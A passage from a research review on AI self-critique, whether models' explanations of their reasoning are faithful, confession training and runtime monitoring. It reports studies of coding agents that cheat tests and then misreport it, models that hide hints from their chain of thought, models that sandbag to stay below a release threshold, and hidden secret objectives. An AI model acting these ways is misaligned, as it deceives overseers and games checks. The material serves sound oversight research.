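A critic can also fail by recognising a flaw and not stating it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured this by comparing two ways of choosing between a model's two answers to the same question. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. The second used the model's written critiques of each answer, judged by how severe the valid criticisms were. If the first method picked better answers, the model's estimates reflected something its critiques had left out.

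Models were better at judging whether an answer was flawed than at stating the flaw for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but the reverse was true for addition and a reading test. On summaries, the gap did not shrink as models grew. The yes-or-no judgement may have relied partly on clues that no critique would mention, such as a careless author's writing style. Even so, this gap is a problem for oversight, because a person can check a stated flaw but can do little with an unexplained judgement that something is wrong.

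### Errors a model corrects only in someone else's text

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked whether models miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them. He put the same false claim, that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own answer, which the model could then continue. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message evidently knows enough to correct it.

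He defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error, but only 20% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

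Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. Ordinary instruction datasets consist mostly of polished answers, and the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might signal a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76.0%.

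He also found a direction in the activations of two small models that separated errors in the user's message from errors in the model's answer. Steering the activations away from the "own answer" end made the models correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

The researcher supplied these errors, so the 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models overlook mistakes in ordinary use. When Tsui showed models their own real errors but presented them as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models definitely had the knowledge to correct that share, but may have lacked it for the rest.

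### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and training often rewards them for getting that answer right. Many learn to stop and reconsider before answering. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small, and for some it was negative, meaning they corrected an error more often in their own answer than when the same error was in the user's. DeepSeek-V3 recovered from its own injected errors 57% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, did so 91% of the time. When "Wait" was added, DeepSeek-V3 recovered 90% of the time.

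The results from 2022 and 2023 are therefore about older models, and GPT-4's performance in 2023 isn't evidence that language models can't correct their reasoning. The newer evidence is also limited. Tsui tested open reasoning models from 2025, mostly on mathematics, and most closed models don't allow researchers to insert an error at the start of an answer. It is still uncertain how far his result extends to the leading models of 2026 or to mistakes of judgement.

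A separate critique step may also help a reasoning model less. If the model has already checked its work in its chain of thought, the remaining errors are the ones its checks missed. Its first answer will be more accurate, which makes the limit on f stricter.

### When the author and the critic share an error

Self-critique depends on a model catching errors in its own answer, but the critique may be wrong for the same reason as the answer. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 100 answers. A critique that misses one error in five, regardless of cause, leaves 4 uncaught. If 15 of the errors come from a false assumption that the critique shares, it misses at least those 15, and repeating the critique won't catch them.

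In the medical example, a model might give in to the user because it wrongly believes that stress is the usual cause of fainting. That belief would also make the new advice look correct when the model reviews it. If the model gave in only because the user objected, it still has the knowledge that produced its first recommendation, and a critique is much more likely to restore that recommendation.

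Kutasov and colleagues found a likely case of a shared error. To select training examples for the blackmail problem, they tried filtering with the preference model from Claude's ordinary training. This worked even worse than the filter that had reduced misconduct to 15%. They think the preference model, which was "similar to Claude itself", was a poor guide to how an AI should behave in such situations.

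However, a judge with the same weights as the assistant does not necessarily fail in the same way. In *QA-LIGN*, the judge was the same model as the assistant before training, a version of Llama fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. Dineen and colleagues chose it because models with safety training often refuse to assess harmful text. Training on its judgements still reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 68.7%, as measured by a separate safety classifier. Evidently, a model that readily produces harmful text can still recognise it when asked a narrow question.

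### When a model optimises its own score

Training on a model's judgements creates a further risk, because the score only approximates what the developers want. Bai and colleagues found that too much reinforcement learning made their models overly harsh, or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts, presumably because such phrases had scored well at first.

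Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction reduced the problem, as did drawing on all 16 principles when labelling. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, it usually assigned each answer a probability close to 0 or 1. Restricting these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 also improved the assistant's behaviour, because training then rewarded extreme replies less.

A reward for self-correction can distort behaviour in its own way. In *QA-LIGN*, the draft receives a score R₁ and the revision a score R₂, each between −1 and 1. If the revision is better, the total reward is

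R₁ + R₂ + 10(R₂ − R₁)

Dineen and colleagues added the last term to encourage real improvement. But a perfect draft followed by a perfect revision earns only 2, while the worst possible draft followed by a perfect revision earns 20. Training could therefore teach a model to write bad drafts. Their training lasted only 100 updates, which may be too short for this to happen, but a developer who used the formula for longer would need to monitor draft quality.

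### Evidence from outside the model

A natural remedy for these problems is to give the critic information that the author did not have. A program can run the code, a search engine can find a source, and another model or a person can read the answer. A test that never rejects a right answer sets f to zero in the formula. This would raise accuracy in the earlier illustration from 0.80 to 0.86 if d and r stayed the same.

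There is evidence that self-critique improves answers when a reliable check is available. Madaan and colleagues found that Self-Refine's gains in mathematics rose from almost nothing to more than 5% when an outside source indicated which answers were wrong. A model's critiques can also help human reviewers. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques from a model. About the same proportion of their criticisms were valid, 73% without help and 71% with it.

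A second copy of the same model is a much weaker source of evidence. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems and compared the results with a majority vote among independent answers. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% accuracy and voting 88.2%. A different model is a better critic, although models trained on similar data may still share some errors. Even a copy can help a little if it receives the answer as someone else's work, so Tsui suggests passing outputs between agents.

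Outside checks are harder to find for the problems that matter most in alignment. Dineen and colleagues note that ethical behaviour has no simple pass-or-fail test like those for code. Developers can sometimes replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, a critic of the medical assistant can check whether the patient has mentioned a new symptom since the first answer, without having to diagnose the patient. The evidence for that check is in the conversation.

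Where no such question exists, the critic can ask for help. *Think Before You Act* proposes that an agent consult a set of rules before each important action, then proceed, correct itself or refer the decision to a person. To refer a decision, the agent only has to detect that something may be wrong, not know how to fix it. A false alarm then takes up a reviewer's time instead of leading the agent to change a correct answer, but errors the agent doesn't notice still go uncorrected.

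## Whether a model's account of itself matches its computation

A critique can improve an answer without revealing how the model produced it. Suppose a medical assistant recommends going to the hospital, withdraws that advice after the user objects, and then restores it after reviewing its own answer. The advice is right again, but the review may not explain why the assistant withdrew it. If the user's objection caused the withdrawal, an accurate explanation has to mention the objection.

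Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the computation that actually produced the output, and a convincing explanation may not be faithful. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess which text a teenager had written, then told them the answer and collected their explanations. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical, and words such as "stereotype" appeared in 68 of its 114 sessions. Yet the bias affected its judgements more than any other model's. One model out of six doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that a model can describe a bias fluently and still be strongly affected by it.

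### Planting a hint

To check whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to know something that influenced the answer, and the simplest way is to introduce the influence themselves. Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models in *Lie to Me* (2026).

The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the researcher counts the hint as an influence and reads the chain of thought to see whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is

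acknowledgement rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, so anyone monitoring the written reasoning would have missed most of the influence. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised these rates a little before the gains levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

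Young's models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times in response to five kinds of written hint, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate depended heavily on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
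| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The models most often left out social pressure, which is the kind of influence that led the medical assistant astray.

Newer models acknowledged hints somewhat more often than older ones from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9% of hints and the older DeepSeek-R1 74.8%, while Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% and the older QwQ-32B 56.3%. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, at 39.7%. A model's size barely predicted how often it acknowledged hints.

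Both studies tested the same DeepSeek-R1 model, so its rise from 39% to 74.8% is not a sign of progress. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The definition clearly affects the result. For the figures above, a judge model decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method looked for telltale words first and asked a panel of judges only about the remaining cases. For the professor hint, it produced a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me check" mentions the professor without acknowledging that his opinion decided the answer.

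Users often see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the reasoning trace. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. But they may just be keeping their answers to multiple-choice questions short, since nobody asked what had influenced them.

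That excuse is weaker when the model has to report on its work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated to pass a test that conflicted with the user's specification. In 97% of the episodes, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In 34%, the agent recognised the conflict but submitted a report that omitted it or implied that the code followed the specification.

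*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also reason unfaithfully on standard benchmarks, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Injecting a concept

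Researchers can plant a hint in a model's input to test what the model reports about that input. To test what it reports about its internal state, they have to know that state too, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known concept into the model's activations.

Lindsey obtained a vector for "dust", for example, by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the residual stream while the model responded.

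A response counted as a success only if it was coherent and reported an injected thought before correctly naming the concept. The order matters because a model can infer an injection from its own output. In one failed trial, the model reported detecting nothing, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported that something was odd.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Among the other models, only Opus 4 did about as well. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported an injection when there was none, and models that had only been pretrained showed no net ability.

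These rates make a correct "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, as the prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study, tells the model. If we treat every unsuccessful trial as a "no", then after a "no" the chance that there was an injection is still

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

Lindsey tested two more mundane explanations for the successes. The vectors might simply make the model say yes, but it didn't say yes more often when he injected them during unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The model might also claim to detect a thought as a way to talk about the concept, so he told it that it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate stayed about the same, at 18%.

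The ability depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. The successful responses also included claims he could not check, such as that a thought felt "overly intense", and he thinks these may be embellishments.

Another experiment tested whether models use their internal states without being told to look for them. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply and asked about it, and the model said the word was an accident. But when he also added the "bread" vector to the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. The model's account of its intentions therefore depended on its earlier activations, which is what introspection requires. The experiment also shows that someone who can change those activations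 can make the account false.

### Two standards for an explanation

These experiments test different things, so it helps to define what a good self-explanation should do. Belinda Li (2026) proposes two standards in *Introspective Interpretability*.

Causal consistency requires the explanation to change when the computation changes. If a medical model's diagnoses depend on users' suggestions, the model should report this, and if training removes the dependence, its report should change too. Li also wants the reverse to hold, so that training a model to say it ignores users' suggestions would make it more likely to ignore them.

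A model has privileged access only if it can explain itself better than another model that has equal resources for training and computation and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. Without this condition, a good self-explanation might be only a good guess that any capable reader of the transcript could make.

Causal consistency requires a model to report that removing a planted hint would change its answer if, and only if, that is true. The acknowledgement rate covers only the cases where the hint seems to have changed the answer, so it can't detect a model that reports this effect every time. If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100, such a model has an acknowledgement rate of 100% but is wrong about the other 70 answers.

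Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing both kinds of case. They trained two Qwen models on the results of their prompt-editing experiments, then showed each model a conversation containing a hint and asked whether removing the hint would change its answer. The training made both models substantially more accurate, although it had not targeted hints. Training can therefore improve causal consistency, at least for yes-or-no questions.

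The models did not need privileged access to do this. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, did about as well or slightly better. Opus is a more capable model, so that comparison does not meet the requirement of equal resources. Karvonen and colleagues therefore took two models of about 8 billion parameters, a Qwen and a Llama, and trained each to predict its own behaviour and the other's. On the general set of prompt edits, a model trained to predict the other's behaviour did so as well as the other model predicted its own.

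Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models to describe features, predict the results of activation patching, and predict the effect of removing part of the input, such as a hint. They report evidence of privileged access in all three tasks.

The results for the first task suggest a more limited advantage. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when describing its own features. On the same features, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 and a much larger Llama model scored 74.1 at best, but Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative, scored 77.0. Li, Guo and colleagues found that models explain a target better when they are more similar to it. A shared way of representing concepts could produce this pattern even if no model has private access to its own workings. The researchers also gave the explainer the vector it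 had to describe, so this task did not test whether a model can inspect its own computation as it happens.

A self-report may be a convenient way to get an explanation even if the model has no privileged access to its own computation. But if an outside model can explain the answer equally well from the transcript, the self-report gives a developer no new information. Privileged access matters most when the cause of an answer left no trace in the text.

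### Rewarding a confession

A more modest goal is for a model to report its conduct, since it can admit that it broke a rule without explaining the computation that led it to do so. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI published a method for training models to make such admissions, which they call confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the method and reports further results.

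After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists the objectives its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can confess and keep that reward.

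Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the second reward, even if the judge can sometimes be fooled. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so training favours cheating. If a false confession would then fool the judge 50% of the time, but a true one with evidence of how the model cheated would convince it 90% of the time, training favours the true confession.

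One experiment used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at recognising bad answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Even a poor judge can check a miscounted sentence once the model has pointed it out in a confession.

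*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes the original method's false-negative rates as low, meaning that confessions seldom missed misbehaviour. In Barak and colleagues' later tests, on situations unlike those in training, training made models much more likely to list bad behaviour as a failed objective instead of saying they were unsure about it. It had little effect when models had not misbehaved, since they already made few false admissions.

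The results varied between tests. On one, where a model deliberately underperforms because a high score would stop its release, training appeared to make confessions worse. In most of these failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out what an auditor would most want to know, that it was trying to stay below the score that would stop its release.

Confessions are also less reliable when the model broke a rule because it was confused. As in self-critique, a model that misread an instruction will probably miss its own error and report that it followed the instruction. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the objectives on its list but not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about.

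Researchers who trained models to confess suggest that a confessing model may have an advantage over an outside monitor, because it shares the original model's weights and can draw on the activations behind its answer. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately to their own conduct than to another model's. The results so far show that training can make a model's reports more honest, but not that those reports rest on privileged access to its own computation.

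Later training may also undo a model's honesty about its failures. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that admissions of failure are unstable under reinforcement learning. A technique called failure-conditional anchoring reduced false claims of success by 12.7 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter model, but had no detectable effect on their average rate in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A developer who relies on confessions would have to retest them after each round of training.

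### Training on known answers, relying on unknown ones

The best argument for training self-reports is that honesty learned in easy cases can carry over to hard ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half, the assistant answered a factual question incorrectly and admitted the error when asked, and in the other half it answered correctly and confirmed its answer.

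They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more. They instructed it to keep the objective confidential. When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it and revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. When it had no secret objective, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. None of its training examples had involved a secret objective.

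This is an impressive result for such a small amount of training, but the secret was written in the model's instructions. Because the model could already read the secret, the training only had to make it more likely to disclose it. A model might not have the same access to a goal it acquired in training. The fine-tuning made the model more honest about its conduct, but the model still pursued the secret objective.

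Models that are willing to confess can also confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals matching no planted behaviour. The wording of the question largely determined which goals it named.

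The researchers could tell these confessions were false because they knew what they had planted. With an ordinary model, the same confession could look like an important discovery. Karvonen and colleagues point out that self-explanations are most valuable where no other method can check them, which is also where nobody can measure their accuracy. They propose testing explanations on similar questions with known answers. A method that fails such a test should be trusted less elsewhere, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will work where the answers are unknown. They cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.

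Training a model to explain its behaviour in its own words is harder than training it to make yes-or-no predictions. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give such explanations, the larger model became better at recognising the influence of a hint, but the smaller one did not. On other behaviours, the explanations helped weak models predict what the target model would do but misled stronger ones, because the explanations included confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

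Barez and colleagues warn that safety-critical decisions may always require verification beyond a model's own account. Some accounts are easier to verify than others. If the medical assistant says that the user's objection changed its advice, a developer can test this by deleting the objection and running the conversation again. If it says that it gave in because it suspected it was being tested, the developer has no single sentence to delete and may have no independent way to check the explanation.

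## The argument that transparency should belong to the running system

Suppose a laboratory works out exactly why the medical assistant gave in to a user in one test conversation. A week later, another user objects to different advice, and the assistant replies before anyone has examined its internal processing. The laboratory's explanation may not fit the new conversation. On one view, this gap between explaining a past response and understanding a new one as it is produced is the main weakness of interpretability, model editing and self-critique, and transparency should be a property of a system while it runs.

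The argument for this view is a composite. Its parts come from authors who were criticising different methods and who recommend different remedies.

### Where the parts come from

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated transparency, or how a model works, from post hoc explanation, or what else people can learn from the model. He warned that the division is not absolute, because some post hoc techniques are also meant to reveal what a model's parameters do. He also saw an advantage in post hoc explanation, which people can apply to an opaque model without reducing its accuracy.

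Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She objected to explaining an opaque model by training a second model to imitate it. She reasoned that the imitation can't be right everywhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. It can also match the original's predictions while relying on different factors. The news organisation ProPublica built an imitation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and that imitation relied on race. Rudin pointed out that COMPAS itself might not use race, since most tools of this kind use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

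Within mechanistic interpretability, her objection applies to transcoders, which imitate part of a model, but not to activation patching, which intervenes on the model itself. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, accepts that such interventions explain particular cases more faithfully, but notes that they are hard to combine into an account of a model's overall behaviour.

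Rudin's alternative is also easier to apply to courts than to chatbots. She describes a three-rule model, based only on age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Nobody knows how to write a set of rules that short for answering questions in English.

Several later authors want developers to build interpretability into models during training. Sengupta and colleagues include mechanistic interpretability in this approach, and imagine a regulator checking a model's circuits against anti-discrimination rules. The blog post *The Interpretability Illusion* instead counts circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) among the post hoc methods it considers inadequate. It argues that a model's goals have already formed by the time anyone applies these tools, and suggests training the SAE together with the model. Neither proposal would by itself ensure that anyone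 examines the model while it serves users.

The demand for runtime checks is clearest in work on AI agents, whose actions may be impossible to undo. *Think Before You Act* criticises Constitutional AI for acting only during training, which makes good behaviour more likely but does not ensure it. It also criticises audits that detect violations only after they happen.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, combines the concerns about design and timing. Yang argues that post hoc tools cannot inspect or correct a computation before it produces an output, and proposes a model whose computation passes through several checkpoints that people can read and change. Of these works, Yang's comes closest to the full argument, but it covers only interpretability and model editing.

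### The argument in steps

Put together, the parts make roughly this argument:

1. Assurance that an action is safe requires evidence about the computation that produced it.
2. Interpretability, model editing and self-critique examine selected cases before release.
3. Real use brings cases unlike the selected ones.
4. Therefore, the assurance lapses once the system is running.

Hardly anyone would deny that real use brings new cases. A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers examine 10,000 conversations drawn at random from ordinary use and find no failures. If p is the true failure rate, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

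(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The model could therefore still fail in up to 3 conversations out of 10,000, or 300 in a million. To lower this limit to one in a million, the researchers would have to examine about 3 million conversations without finding a failure.

This assumes that they recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to about 600 in a million. Even 10,000 careful examinations would be a huge task with current tools, because attribution graphs explain only a minority of prompts well.

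The calculation also assumes that later use resembles the sample. Suppose 1% of real conversations are of a kind missing from the sample, and the model fails in a tenth of them. That alone would produce 1,000 failures in a million conversations, more than three times the limit.

People may look for failures that benefit them. In Lipton's example, borrowers can raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, even though this doesn't make them more able to repay a loan.

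Using a model can also change the cases it is applied to. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. Patients with asthma had died less often in the training data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, these patients would get less treatment and the prediction would become false.

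The original sample still bounds the failure rate for familiar kinds of use after release, so it is too strong to say that the assurance "lapses" on the day of release. The assurance weakens as use moves away from what the researchers examined.

The calculation supports checking systems in use, but not necessarily looking inside them. Companies already collect a lot of data from live systems, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, response times and completed tasks measure whether a system serves the company that deploys it. They don't measure, for example, whether it helps users verify its answers. Data from live use can therefore leave open the same questions that a test before release does.

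### What a fixed set of weights can guarantee

The argument also leaves out the fact that the model has the same weights in the laboratory and in live conversation, unless the developer updates it. A general fact proved about those weights would hold for every input, including inputs nobody had examined.

Yang describes decision trees and linear regression as models that people can read before using them. The structure of such a model fully determines what it does with any input, so watching it run reveals nothing new. If a triage program consisted of the single rule "send anyone who has lost consciousness to hospital", a doctor could approve the rule once and would have no reason to monitor the program's reasoning.

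Runtime transparency is therefore most valuable where researchers lack general knowledge about a model, and they lack nearly all such knowledge about language models. Wu and colleagues often couldn't obtain a useful guarantee even for the tiny networks they studied. But researchers could benefit without a complete theory of a language model. For example, a proof that no input could make a model reveal a stored password would remove one reason to monitor it.

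Users would still need to know that the proof applied to the model they were using. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not use public documentation and ordinary access to the models to verify that the model a provider had evaluated was the one it was serving.

The weights are also only part of a deployed system. A provider can steer activations, change how the system picks tokens or filter its output without altering the weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that providers supply cryptographic evidence of the weights and settings in use, and keep a tamper-evident log of changes. This would make the running system more transparent without anyone having to interpret the model's activations.

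### Methods that already act at runtime

The premise that the three families only examine selected cases before release is inaccurate for each of them, in different ways.

Most mechanistic research studies finished models in a laboratory, but some of its tools can also work on live inputs. Naseem lists monitoring deployed systems among the uses of mechanistic interpretability, and a probe needs only the activations the model already computes. But even a live probe can miss an unfamiliar kind of case.

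*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems at runtime and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial use, so runtime controls in general do not require a new kind of model. The ratings describe what technology is available, not how well it works. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that deploys a model itself. Many of them also operate outside the model and do not explain its computation.

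Model editing doesn't fit the premise because it changes the weights the model uses at runtime. An edit can also succeed without making the model easier to understand. For example, a developer might correct a fact by fine-tuning without learning how the model had stored it.

The known weaknesses of edits concern their effects, not when someone examined the model. Yang's main complaint is similarly that editing changes one specific type of behaviour at a time and needs labelled data for each type.

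Self-critique can also happen at runtime, as it does in Self-Refine. *Think Before You Act* proposes that agents check rules before each important action, and tests this in a multi-agent system that manages supermarket supplies. The agents reason about the rules in writing. One rule requires human approval for any order above $10,000.

Across 40 runs of four scenarios, the agents made the right decision 38 times, with an average delay of 0.65 seconds. The test was small and covered only one business. By the same 95% standard as before, the true error rate for such runs could be as high as about 15%.

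Critique during training would still be useful even if critique at runtime succeeded. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls the two approaches complements. Constitutional AI shapes a model's dispositions, while runtime rules determine what an agent is permitted to do. A spending limit can contain the damage if training has failed, and good training can help in situations that no rule covers.

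### When the computation matters

Moreover, some actions probably do not require evidence about the computation behind them. Yang's example of a checkpoint is an agent handling a customer's refund request, where the company audits the amount before the agent proceeds. But the company could check the amount just as well by reading the payment order, whatever kind of model produced it. The $10,000 limit can be checked the same way.

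Evidence about the computation is more useful when the harm is hard to recognise in the action. Bad medical advice can sound sensible, and a model can hide a vulnerability in code that passes every test. A reviewer who knew that a user's objection or a secret trigger had shaped the output would have a reason to reject it.

Yang rules out explanations that are available only after the output, because by then any unsafe content already exists. But unsafe content usually does no harm until somebody receives it or a program acts on it, so a company can hold back a finished answer or a draft order while checking it.

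Yang accepts that people can reject bad text in this way, but has a better objection to relying on a written chain of thought. The text may not reflect the computation, so a reviewer can reject an answer without finding out what caused it. That may be enough for a hospital that only needs to stop bad advice, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know the cause.

### Four demands in one

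The call for runtime transparency combines four demands, which a system can meet separately:

- Timing: the information is available before the output takes effect.
- Coverage: the information includes whatever matters in the particular case.
- Dependence: the output depends on what the information describes, so that changing it would change the output.
- Control: a person or program can use the information to stop or correct the output.

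A live explanation can meet the demand for timing without meeting the other three. Suppose the medical assistant displays its most active concepts while it writes. A user says that stress caused the fainting, and the assistant withdraws its advice to go to hospital. A second before the reply appears, the display shows "stress, fainting, reassurance".

The information arrives in time, but the tool behind the display has no feature for a user's disagreement, so it misses the real cause of the reply. "Stress" may be active only because the user mentioned it, and suppressing that concept might leave the reply unchanged. Only the patient sees the display, and they cannot tell that anything has gone wrong.

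How quickly a system must explain an action depends on the action. A chat user expects a reply within seconds, but a large order might wait hours for a manager's approval, so a method too slow for the chat could still explain the order in time.

Coverage and dependence are harder to assess. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose formal conditions for both in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, which develops such models, so they stand to benefit from the case against post hoc methods, but their definitions are still useful.

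Madsen and colleagues' approach divides the score of each possible output into contributions from named concepts and an unexplained remainder. If the concepts contribute 4 of the 5 points in a score, coverage is 80%. Reporting the remainder shows how much is unexplained, but the remainder could still contain the part that matters for safety. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the approach makes the whole model understandable.

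For dependence, they require an explanation to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If Δ is the observed change in an output's score and Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, the condition is

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest error they will accept. If the display attributes 2 points of a reply's score to "stress", removing that concept should lower the score by about 2. A probe makes no such prediction. As Madsen and colleagues point out, it shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

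The supermarket test shows that an agent's decision may not depend on its written reasoning. In both wrong decisions, the agent retrieved the right rules and, in its reasoning, correctly identified the conflict, but then reached the wrong conclusion. One error involved a $45,000 order that needed human approval. *Think Before You Act* reports that every escalation to a person was justified, but this measure does not count escalations that should have happened and didn't.

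Even very good information about a model's internals may not provide control over its behaviour. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, had a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, triage 400 medical cases. Its answers identified 65 of the 144 cases that described a hazard. A linear probe on its activations did far better, with a 98.2% chance of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one.

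The researchers then tried to make the model act on this information. Strong steering towards the activations of correctly recognised hazards corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Increasing the values of SAE features associated with hazards changed none of the decisions.

The probe's score may overstate how well the model represented the hazards. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. If the researchers trained the probe on both sets together, as they seem to have done, a probe that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would have scored about 83%.

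The probe could still be useful despite the disappointing steering results. A hospital could hold back the model's reply whenever the probe gave a high score and pass the case to a nurse. The probe would supply the information in time, the hold would make the output depend on it, and the nurse would have the control that steering did not provide. The hospital would still have to test the probe on real messages and make sure it didn't send the nurse more cases than she could review.

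Other evidence is needed only after something has gone wrong. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that people must be able to reconstruct what an agent did, check whether it complied with policy and attribute responsibility. It divides the necessary mechanisms into those that detect problems, those that enforce rules and those that recover missing evidence, and concludes that an audit cannot get everything it needs at any single point in time. If the $45,000 order went through without approval, a record of the agent's reasoning could help the company find the faulty step before the next order, though it could not bring the money back.

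## Monitoring and steering a model while it runs

A company that wants to stop a $45,000 order before it goes through needs a check that runs while the agent is working. Several developers now run such checks on language models that the public uses. Some checks examine the model's activations, and others examine its written reasoning. Developers can also steer a model by changing its activations as it runs.

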